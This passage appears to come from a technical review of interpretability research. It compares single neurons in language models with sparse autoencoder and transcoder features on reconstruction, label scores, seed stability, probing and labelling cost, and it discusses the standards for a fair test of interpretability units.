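The method trains components so that only a few are needed on any given input. It tests whether the others are unnecessary by removing random amounts of them and checking that the output stays the same. The unit of description is a part of the model itself, as with neurons, but training determines its boundaries, as with a dictionary. The researchers demonstrated the method on small artificial models whose correct components they knew, which is a much easier setting than a large language model.

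## Comparing transcoder features with single neurons

Researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries largely because dictionary features scored better on automated interpretability tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski trace this preference to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, a 2025 paper that Shabalin co-wrote. In October 2026 the two asked what transcoders add to neurons and concluded that many transcoder features are approximate copies of single neurons.

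### Label scores and the effect of a cut-off

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* tests labels with a detection method, in which a language model reads a label and some passages and judges whether each passage activated the feature. This yes-or-no judgment suits SAE features because they are exactly zero on nearly all tokens. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so researchers first have to decide how strong its activation must be to count as active.

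In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept the ten neurons with the highest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. The table shows how well a language model could predict a unit's activity from its label, where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Unit | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
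| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The cut-off removed about 85% of the gap between neurons and SAE features, so most of the gap came from the neurons' weak activations. But ten neurons reproduce little of the MLP block's output. In Gemma, they account for 16% of its variance, compared with 70% for the SAE.

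Neurons also showed almost no absorption, but neurons with random weights showed almost none either, so the result isn't evidence that neurons represent clean concepts. SAEs did better at removing spurious correlations, but Ye and colleagues found that score highly unstable, and it comes from one of the SAEBench metrics that Chanin advises researchers to drop.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. This rater could interpret 14 ordinary neurons, 18 neurons with the cut-off, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. All four kinds had a similar number of units for broader concepts (8 to 11). The ratings support the claim that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features, but neurons compare less well with transcoder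 features.

### Replacing MLP blocks with their strongest neurons

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* supplied different evidence for dictionaries. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, it reports that neurons do worse than transcoders on two measures when the number of active units is the same. The first is reconstruction, which researchers often express as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

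Here y is the MLP block's actual output, ŷ is the approximation and ȳ is the average output. An FVU of 0 means the approximation is perfect, and always predicting the average gives an FVU of 1.

The second measure concerns replacement, or how well the model's predictions survive when the approximation takes the place of the real MLP blocks. If p(t) is the probability that the original model gives to the next token t, and q(t) is the probability after the replacement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

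KL = Σ_t p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement gives each 0.5, it is about 0.37.

Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed Anthropic's result on Gemma 3 4B, where neurons even had an FVU above 1. They then added a small correction. If y_k is the block's output when only its k strongest neurons are active, the corrected output is

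ŷ = W · y_k + b

Each layer has one matrix W, which initially changes nothing, and one vector b. The researchers trained both on roughly 160 million tokens to reduce FVU and KL divergence together. After training, the neurons had lower KL divergence than the transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and other models, but the transcoders still had clearly better reconstruction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a transcoder in which each feature could be active only when a particular neuron was among the strongest. It reconstructed less accurately than an ordinary transcoder, with an FVU of 0.221 rather than 0.195, but its KL divergence was lower, at 1.15 rather than 1.29.

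The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because the correction was trained to reduce KL divergence directly and the published transcoders were not fine-tuned this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the scaling of their training loss from a 2025 paper by Karvonen on fine-tuning SAEs, so they could have fine-tuned the transcoders similarly. The correction also changes the neurons slightly. Neuron i normally adds the direction w_i to the residual stream, but with the correction it adds W·w_i, so the replacement no longer consists only of the model's own parts.

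According to the paper's appendix, transcoders reconstruct better than neurons with the linear correction, but not better than neurons that also have a trained shortcut from the block's input. The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 can have such a shortcut too, so a fair comparison would give one to both transcoders and neurons.

### Defining a neuron feature

The idea that transcoder features can be neurons in disguise came from comparing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same behaviour once with neurons and once with transcoder features, and found that many features had a neuron counterpart with similar text examples, connections and effects on the output.

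To count such pairs, the researchers had to compare directions. A transcoder feature reads one encoder direction, e, and writes one decoder direction, d. Splitting a gated neuron by the sign of its activation gives two units of the same form. Their encoder directions are the sum and difference of the neuron's two rows, W_up,i + W_gate,i and W_up,i − W_gate,i, and their decoder directions are w_i and −w_i.

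A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same sign-split neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, even the best of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to the neuron. However, at a similarity of 0.7, only 49% of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, so a feature can meet the threshold and still differ considerably from the neuron.

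### How common neuron features are

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The next table gives results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
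| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (a CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The share of the dictionary rises with Gemma model size because larger models have more neurons, while the number of features stays at about 262,000.

Neuron features account for more than half of activations in 10 of the 13 public transcoders on which the paper bases its main claim. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the whole second half of each model, they do so in only 7, and their share falls to 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B. The share is also lower, between 13% and 25%, in the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. "Over half" is therefore a fair description of many public transcoders in later layers, but it does not hold for transcoders in general.

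Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. The two results are compatible, because Ye and colleagues required a closer match and counted features in the dictionary, not activations. They also compared only decoder directions.

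Neuron features are less common in early layers. In the first third of the layers, they make up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, and less once the researchers remove nodes with little influence. In the last third, they make up at least 40% for every transcoder except the Llama 3.2 1B one, which comes close. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. These findings may help explain why Transluce's neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of dictionary features, although Transluce compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders.

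Neuron features usually aren't exact duplicates of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest. The neuron's activation often predicts very accurately when the feature fires, so such a feature behaves much like its neuron with a higher threshold.

A case study of arithmetic tested whether the copies also serve the same function. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream. When they subtracted these features' contributions from the original model, accuracy fell to 31%.

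Of the 87 features, 63 closely resemble the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the other 24 to be artefacts of training, because removing those alone had no noticeable effect. However, accuracy was 75% with only the 63 removed and 31% with all 87 removed. The 24 features therefore seem to matter once the others are gone, perhaps as a backup. This weakens the evidence that accuracy depends only on the neuron-like features.

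### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

A transcoder can predict an MLP block's output well and still respond differently from the block when the input changes. The Jacobian describes each one's response as a table, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j increases slightly. A mismatch in these responses matters for circuits because attribution depends on how a change in one unit affects the next.

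For a transcoder, each active feature adds one simple table to the Jacobian, made from its decoder and encoder directions. The MLP block's Jacobian is a similar sum over its neurons:

J_transcoder = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ, over the active features f

J_MLP = Σ_i w_i (∇a_i)ᵀ, over all neurons i

Here ∇a_i is the gradient of neuron i's activation with respect to the block's input. To compare the two tables, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each as a single list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder from Gemma Scope 2 scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while its other features alone scored about 0.05. Across the late layers of six such transcoders, the model's strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder at the same level of sparsity.

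Part of this follows from the definition, since a neuron feature's contribution closely resembles one term of the second sum. But a feature that accurately combined several neurons should also have raised the score, and the non-neuron features together hardly raised it. This is good evidence that the non-neuron features don't capture how the block reacts to small changes.

This result is weaker evidence that these features are useless. A feature may still correspond to a real concept in the activations even if it misrepresents how the block computes that concept. The researchers also tested only small changes, whereas Anthropic checks its graphs by suppressing features or activating them strongly. Neuron features don't make the transcoder a close match for the block either, since 0.3 is far from 1.

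### Features that change with the random seed

A dictionary's training starts from random weights set by a seed. If the dictionary recovers units that exist in the model, training with another seed should yield mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs with different seeds on identical data in the same order.

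Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small research model. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

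Many of the features with no match in another run were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs. They should have agreed more if these readable features came from a large stock of real concepts from which each run made a different selection, since larger dictionaries have room for more of the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

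Transcoder features can differ between training runs, but everyone who studies the same model finds the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether the features that recur across runs correspond to single neurons. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and used a threshold of 0.7 both for matching features between transcoders and for matching features to neurons.

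| Features in the dictionary | Stable across seeds | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Neuron features were very stable, with more than 90% reappearing in the other run. Making the dictionary about 30 times as large little more than doubled the number of stable features. The largest dictionary had about 22,000 stable features, and the layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron is split by sign. Fewer than half of those stable features were neuron features, so the similar totals don't mean that the transcoder mostly rediscovered the neurons.

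The exception is larger for JumpReLU transcoders, which use the same type of activation function as Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's CLTs. With 262,000 features, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix without explaining it, although their abstract states that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The result rules out the idea that these 54,000 features are accidents of the seed, but it doesn't prove that they are real parts of the model's computation, since the training method can bias two runs in the same way.

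The starting weights explain some of the instability in TopK transcoders. In one with 262,000 features, the encoders of features that match neurons had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions by the end of training. The encoders of other features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, so a different seed would yield different features. This fits the finding in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs score surprisingly well even when their directions must stay near a random start. However, in the one JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this way, most active features moved far from their starting directions, including those that don't match neurons.

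The researchers also tried starting each encoder near a neuron's direction. Most encoders stayed there during training, and the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. This alignment is weak evidence about which directions are right, because it came from the starting positions the researchers chose. The neuron features of ordinary transcoders are more informative, because their encoders started in random directions and moved toward neurons during training.

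### Probing, phrases and weak activations

DeepMind's harmful-intent test had compared SAE features with a linear probe but not with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly addressed this omission by testing neurons and transcoder features on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs. Neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features on all eight models. With a single unit per probe, the average AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.856 for neurons and 0.845 for transcoder features. The difference was larger in Gemma 2 2B, where neurons averaged 0.851 and transcoder features 0.780.

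One of the paper's tables labels these neurons "dense", which suggests that the probes could also use weak activations that a transcoder would set to zero. The tasks don't include harmful intent, and the comparison doesn't test how either kind of probe generalises to unfamiliar data.

Transcoders did better than neurons at detecting bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". The researchers tested 1,500 bigrams in the first six layers and made the task hard by including negative examples in which one of the two words appeared without the other. Neurons still reached an average AUROC of 0.988, so the researchers checked what the chosen units respond to. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right bigram 75.6% of the time, while the top passage for the chosen neuron almost never did.

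The 75.6% comes from Gemma Scope 2 alone. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder, so the way a dictionary is trained makes a large difference. The check also makes the neurons' success on the 113 tasks weaker evidence, because a unit can classify a phrase well without representing it, and the same may be true of the concepts in those tasks.

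To compare readability, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a further passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the passages covered the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. Bricken and colleagues had warned about this weakness in 2023. It matters because, as Transluce had found, neurons with a large influence on a behaviour are sometimes only moderately active. Shabalin and Piotrowski had no human raters, so these results depend on a language model's judgement.

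One example shows how a dictionary can help with polysemantic neurons. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound similar, such as "ted" and "teddy". None of them stands for red alone. A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red", and the researchers could approximate the decoder of one of them as a sum of four neurons:

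d ≈ 0.68 n₁ + 0.38 n₂ + 0.15 n₃ + 0.09 n₄

n₁ is the direction of the neuron for "red" and "transparent", and n₂ is the direction of the colour neuron. The sum has a similarity of 0.85 to the feature, while n₁ alone has 0.73. A person reading only the neurons would have to notice that they fire together and work out what they have in common. The transcoder does this automatically, although Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

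In attribution graphs, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also accounted for more of the influence on the output than neurons did, at 10 to 100 active units per token. The TopK transcoders didn't have this advantage.

### A model whose units are known

These comparisons are all limited because nobody knows the right units of an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model for which they have a reasonable answer. Korznikov and Dontsov had also worked on *Sanity Checks*, which used artificial data for the same reason. The new model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active on a token, so the block's output is always a sum of eight known directions.

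These neurons are much easier to label than ordinary ones. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from passages that don't with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story and another to loud noises.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of which could be active at a time. For every neuron's output direction, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE could in principle have reproduced the MLP's output exactly by using the neurons' directions as its decoder, but it learned different directions in training. The transcoder also matched the neurons more closely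 than the SAE at other sparsity levels and with other designs.

This is good evidence for preferring transcoders to SAEs when the aim is to explain an MLP block. It is less encouraging about transcoders themselves, because an average of 0.709 means that many directions were poorly recovered under nearly ideal conditions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained an MLP block to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new block had the same design and number of neurons as the original, but it reproduced only 72.6% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7.

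The test can't show that neurons are the right units in ordinary models, because Korznikov and colleagues built their model so that its neurons would be. A second experiment suggests how ordinary neurons might differ. The researchers trained a block with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the sparse block, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block mixed the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse block. For example, one mixed the roles of neurons that help predict body parts, verbs and expressions of time.

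If a real MLP block resembles this compressed copy, its neurons are mixtures, and separating them requires a dictionary. But later layers have many neuron features, which suggests that neurons in real blocks are less mixed than the copy's, at least when they are strongly active.

### Cross-layer transcoders and mixture-of-experts models

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied base models, mostly in English, and mainly used single-layer transcoders. Anthropic's method depends on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and the two researchers have only preliminary results for these, from two small public CLTs. The more a CLT feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as a hint that the connections across layers aren't faithful to the model. The pattern could also result from the design of CLTs, because a neuron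 writes only to its own layer, so a feature that correctly summarised a computation spread over several layers wouldn't match any single neuron.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This gives the layer far more neurons than an ordinary layer that uses similar compute. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the neuron chosen for a bigram had the right phrase in its top passage 20.1% of the time, far more often than in ordinary models.

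A layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has room for about two per neuron, one for each sign, with none left to learn anything else. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one such layer, it had neuron features for only 25.6% of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice means not using them on mixture-of-experts models. There is little direct evidence for this advice so far, since they trained transcoders on only one layer of one mixture-of-experts model.

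## What evidence should decide the choice of unit

Researchers have tested neurons and dictionary features on such different tasks that few results bear directly on the choice between them. The table lists the main comparisons and the decision each can support.

| Study | Unit tested | Compared with | Task | Measure | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | SAE features | Linear probe | Detecting harmful requests | AUROC on unfamiliar data | Use a linear probe when labels are plentiful |
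| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE features | Five standard classifiers | 113 classification tasks | AUROC | Use standard classifiers even when labels are scarce or noisy |
| Wu and colleagues | SAE features | Prompting, fine-tuning, difference-in-means | Steering towards a named concept | Ratings by a language model | Don't pick features for steering by their automatic labels |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | SAE features | Conversation and other auditing tools | Finding a hidden behaviour | Success rate | Try conversational tools before a ready-made SAE |
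| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT features | A separate transcoder for each layer | Tracing an answer to the prompt | Share of influence explained | Prefer a CLT if the graph should explain more |
| Ye and colleagues | Neurons | SAE and transcoder features | Predicting activity from a label | Accuracy of the prediction | Don't choose SAEs for their label scores alone |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons | SAE features | Subject–verb agreement | Faithfulness and completeness | Trace simple behaviours with neurons |
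| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons | Transcoder features | Replacing MLP blocks, detecting concepts and phrases | KL divergence, FVU, AUROC | Start with neurons in late layers, use transcoders for specific phrases |

The last three studies cover both neurons and dictionary features, but their tasks are far from safety work. The two experiments closest to safety work, on harmful requests and hidden behaviours, included no neurons. None of the eight studies compares neurons with dictionary features on a practical safety task while using the same method to describe both.

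We can't fill this gap by combining results from separate studies, because their models, datasets and dictionaries were too different.

### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test needs strong baselines that don't rely on interpretability, such as prompting, searching the training data or training an ordinary classifier. Without them, researchers may credit a unit with a success that any sensible method would have achieved. Marks concludes that when someone finds a good baseline for a task on which SAEs had seemed to excel, the earlier success is weaker evidence for SAEs, and tasks that need interpretability are rarer than people thought.

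The conclusion to draw from a comparison with SAEs depends on the baseline. When semantic search worked well in the auditing game, Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. When linear probes found spurious correlations, he mostly shifted the credit from SAEs to another interpretability method, because the researchers had examined what the probe responded to. A test should therefore include both a baseline that uses interpretability and one that doesn't, or its result will be hard to understand.

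Researchers should also compare neurons and features at the same sparsity. An attribution graph that includes every neuron explains all the influence on the output, because it leaves nothing for error nodes. At 10 to 100 active units per token, however, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders explain more than neurons do. A researcher could therefore make neurons look perfect or poor just by choosing how many to keep. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about the 64 strongest neurons. They set a separate cut-off for each layer, because a single cut-off would select too many neurons from layers with much larger activations.

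They also recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Otherwise one label has to cover two sets of passages that may have little in common, and the neuron gets a low score because of the labelling method. Splitting by sign doubles the number of units to label but doesn't change L0, since a neuron can't be positive and negative on the same token.

A comparison of neurons with learned features should match where in the model they are read, as well as sparsity. Neurons exist only inside MLP blocks, so the natural comparison is with a transcoder trained on the same blocks. An SAE on the residual stream also describes what the attention blocks have written there, so if it did better than neurons, the reason might be its location rather than the unit.

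The same describer should label both units, with the same number of attempts. Transluce's explainer produced descriptions of a single neuron that scored from 0.01 to 0.86, so a team that sampled 25 descriptions for each neuron and only one for each feature would largely be measuring the difference in attempts. Even a shared describer can favour one unit. Transluce trained its explainer and simulator on neurons, so a general-purpose model, or one trained on an equal mix of neurons and features, would be safer. The test passages should cover the full range of activations, because that is where neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features.

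Causal tests on the original model guard against mistaking a property of the dictionary for a property of the model. Researchers should predict the effect of suppressing a unit, then suppress it and compare the result with that of suppressing random units that are about as active. The change should be the same size for neurons and features, relative to the length of the residual stream vector, because a larger change usually has a larger effect whatever its direction.

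Researchers should train each dictionary with several random seeds and repeat the whole test each time, or they may report a feature that another seed would not have produced. Neurons don't need this, but their stability doesn't make them more meaningful, because a stable neuron can still be polysemantic. The seed can also matter a great deal for other learned tools. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a test of whether a tool can reveal that a model has made something up. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare versions of their tool.

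Detecting a known concept and finding an unknown one require separate tests, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Transluce, for example, found its addition neurons only because its researchers could label every sum by its last digit. The neurons' descriptions would not have led anyone to them. Methods for detecting known concepts need to beat a classifier trained on labels, while methods for finding unknown ones need to beat clustering, semantic search or a language model that reads the texts and suggests patterns.

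### Weighting label scores by frequency

Researchers usually summarise how readable a dictionary is by averaging the label scores of its features. If feature i has the score s_i, the average over M features is

uniform score = (s_1 + … + s_M) / M

Smith and colleagues argue that this average can mislead, because a frequent feature that nobody can interpret does more harm than a rare one. They recommend also weighting each score by p_i, the share of tokens on which the feature fires:

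weighted score = (p_1 s_1 + … + p_M s_M) / (p_1 + … + p_M)

The uniform score is the expected score of a feature picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted score is the expected score of a feature picked from those active on a piece of text, which is closer to what a researcher sees when investigating a prompt.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference between uniform and frequency-weighted scores with a deliberately bad dictionary. Suppose the activation vector has N entries and the dictionary has M features. N of the features reproduce the vector completely but mean nothing to a person, and the other M − N each detect one bigram. Let N = 4,096 and M = 32,768, and give each bigram feature a perfect score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The uniform score is 28,672 / 32,768 = 0.875. If each bigram feature fires once in 100,000 tokens and each of the others fires on every token,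 an average of 0.29 bigram features and 4,096 meaningless ones are active at a time, so the weighted score is below 0.0001. The bigram features raise the uniform score even though the dictionary explains almost nothing.

Real dictionaries are less extreme, but a small share of their features can still account for most of the activity. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features that match single neurons made up 8.9% of the dictionary and 63.8% of activations. Suppose these neuron features had an average label score of 0.6 and all others 0.9. The dictionary would score 0.87 if every feature counted equally and 0.71 if features were weighted by their activations. A second dictionary with the two averages swapped would score 0.63 and 0.79, so the choice of weighting could decide which dictionary looks better.

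The DeepMind team got different results from uniform and weighted scores for SAEs it trained on Gemma 2 9B. Uniform scores showed no clear pattern across designs, but weighted scores showed that labels generally became less accurate as more features were active per token (higher L0). The exceptions were SAEs with an extra penalty on frequent features, whose labels improved at high L0. The team could not explain this improvement.

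Weighted scores have a drawback for safety work, because a dictionary could lose every feature for rare and dangerous behaviours and keep almost the same score. The weights also depend on the text, since features specific to chat fire more often on conversations than on web pages. Researchers should therefore report both weighted and unweighted scores, and compute the weights on the kind of text they want to investigate. For neurons, they must first apply an activation cut-off, or every neuron would count as active on almost every token.

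### Rival standards for judging the results

Even a fair test won't settle the choice of unit if people disagree about what interpretability is for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how the team's aims changed over the previous year. The team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and now looks for problems that suit its strengths and matter directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Researchers start with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new methods only when these fail.

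In a companion post, Google DeepMind adds that interpretability can have a significant impact without a near-complete understanding of models. It proposes, for example, investigating why a model took a harmful action. By this standard, neither neurons nor dictionary features should be the default. For each, researchers have to show that it adds something to the simple methods on a particular task.

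*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise it. A team could, for example, spend a year improving a classifier's score on new jailbreaks without learning anything about why models comply with them. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can foresee the use of the most important breakthroughs, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's approach leaves some room for work without a foreseeable use, since the companion post also recommends exploratory projects that start from a setting likely to be useful. The objection is a reason to keep studying dictionaries and neurons without an immediate application, but it doesn't favour either.

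Marks would judge a tool by whether it lets people oversee a model's reasoning when no labelled data isolates the part that worries them. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is much more useful than a rough version, and argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Gaps in a dictionary or some polysemantic neurons would then be acceptable, as long as a person can understand the units well enough to decide which ones the model should be allowed to rely on.

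To apply this standard, researchers could compare neurons and dictionary features directly by using each in SHIFT, the method Marks described for making a classifier of biographies ignore gender. They would test both versions on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated, and compare the results with a baseline of deleting gendered words.

A complete decomposition would require units that cover everything the model computes, are readable, and reappear when someone repeats the analysis. Neither neurons nor dictionary features meet all these conditions, because many neurons are hard to read, and dictionary features reconstruct activations imperfectly and change with the random seed used in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski say their findings cast doubt on whether dictionary learning can separate concepts that share neurons within a layer.

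The standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same result. If simpler methods found five out of ten hidden behaviours, a tool that found nine would be a great success by DeepMind's standard. The same tool could be inadequate for someone whose safety plan depends on a complete list of a model's concepts, because the behaviour it missed could be the one that matters.

### What each unit costs to use

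Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, or 917,504 units if we count the two signs separately. If someone trains an SAE with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers, the number of features is

32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576

There are only 14% more SAE features than sign-split neurons. Transluce spent about $21,000 to describe both signs of every neuron, or 2.3 cents per description. At that price, describing the SAE features would cost about $24,000. The two totals are similar only because of the SAE width chosen here. With 131,072 features per layer, describing all 4.2 million features would cost about $96,000.

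At the smaller width, the main difference is that features require training a dictionary. A new model needs new labels with either unit, because neuron 500 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another. With features, someone also has to train new SAEs and check that they work.

Suppose an outside auditor examines 20 models of this size. Labelling the neurons would cost 20 × $21,000 = $420,000. Dictionary features would cost $480,000 for the labels plus 20 × T. If a laboratory studies a single model for a long time, it pays T once and can use the dictionary in hundreds of investigations. To justify the extra cost, a dictionary must add a value to each investigation of at least

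(T + $3,000) / n

where n is the number of investigations per model. An auditor who runs 5 investigations on each model therefore needs a benefit 100 times as large as a laboratory that runs 500 on one model. It makes sense for the auditor to start with neurons unless a good public dictionary already exists, and for the laboratory to accept a smaller advantage as a reason to train one.

A laboratory that wants to follow a model through training can end up in the auditor's position, because a dictionary trained at one checkpoint may not suit the next. Fine-tuned versions of a model are easier, because researchers can try to reuse the original's neuron labels or dictionary, though they need to check that either still fits. Auditors can also save money by describing only the units they need. At Transluce's price, describing the 257 neurons in its Dallas circuit would cost about $6, although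 someone would still have to search a large collection of text for the passages that activate them.

### Models that read activations

Researchers who use neurons or dictionary features work from a list of units fixed before the investigation begins. Several teams have instead trained language models to describe activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary sentences.

Transluce's system still contains a dictionary. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an encoder that reads the activations a at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computes

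a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts on each token. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives a′ and a question about the model. Because the decoder never receives the original activations and the encoder never receives the question, training favours concepts that help with many questions. The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the concepts active on the previous 16. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

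The concept layer is much like an SAE, but it is trained to predict text instead of reconstructing activations. Huang and colleagues compared the two using Transluce's pipeline for describing neurons. With less than 36 million tokens of training data, the decoder's concepts had better label scores than SAE features, but SAEs with 50 active features scored higher when there was more data. SAE features were also more often directly relevant when the researchers added a known concept to the activations. But when they replaced the encoder with a fixed SAE, the decoder answered questions poorly. Concepts that are easy for people to read are evidently not always the most useful to a decoder.

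Sparsity also made the decoder worse at recognising the harmful request in one of three jailbreak tests. The decoder recognised the request more than three times as often when the researchers removed the concept layer and gave the decoder the activations directly.

Huang and colleagues' experiment on Llama's mistakes with decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9 comes close to the missing comparison of neurons and learned concepts. When they asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Meng and colleagues had already corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates. Both units led to the same explanation, but Huang and colleagues did not test which one would lead an investigator to it more reliably.

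Activation oracles have no concept layer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation vector v from the studied model into the oracle's own activations h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives the inserted vector the same length as h, whichever layer it comes from. A question in plain words follows. The team trained its oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that required predicting nearby words.

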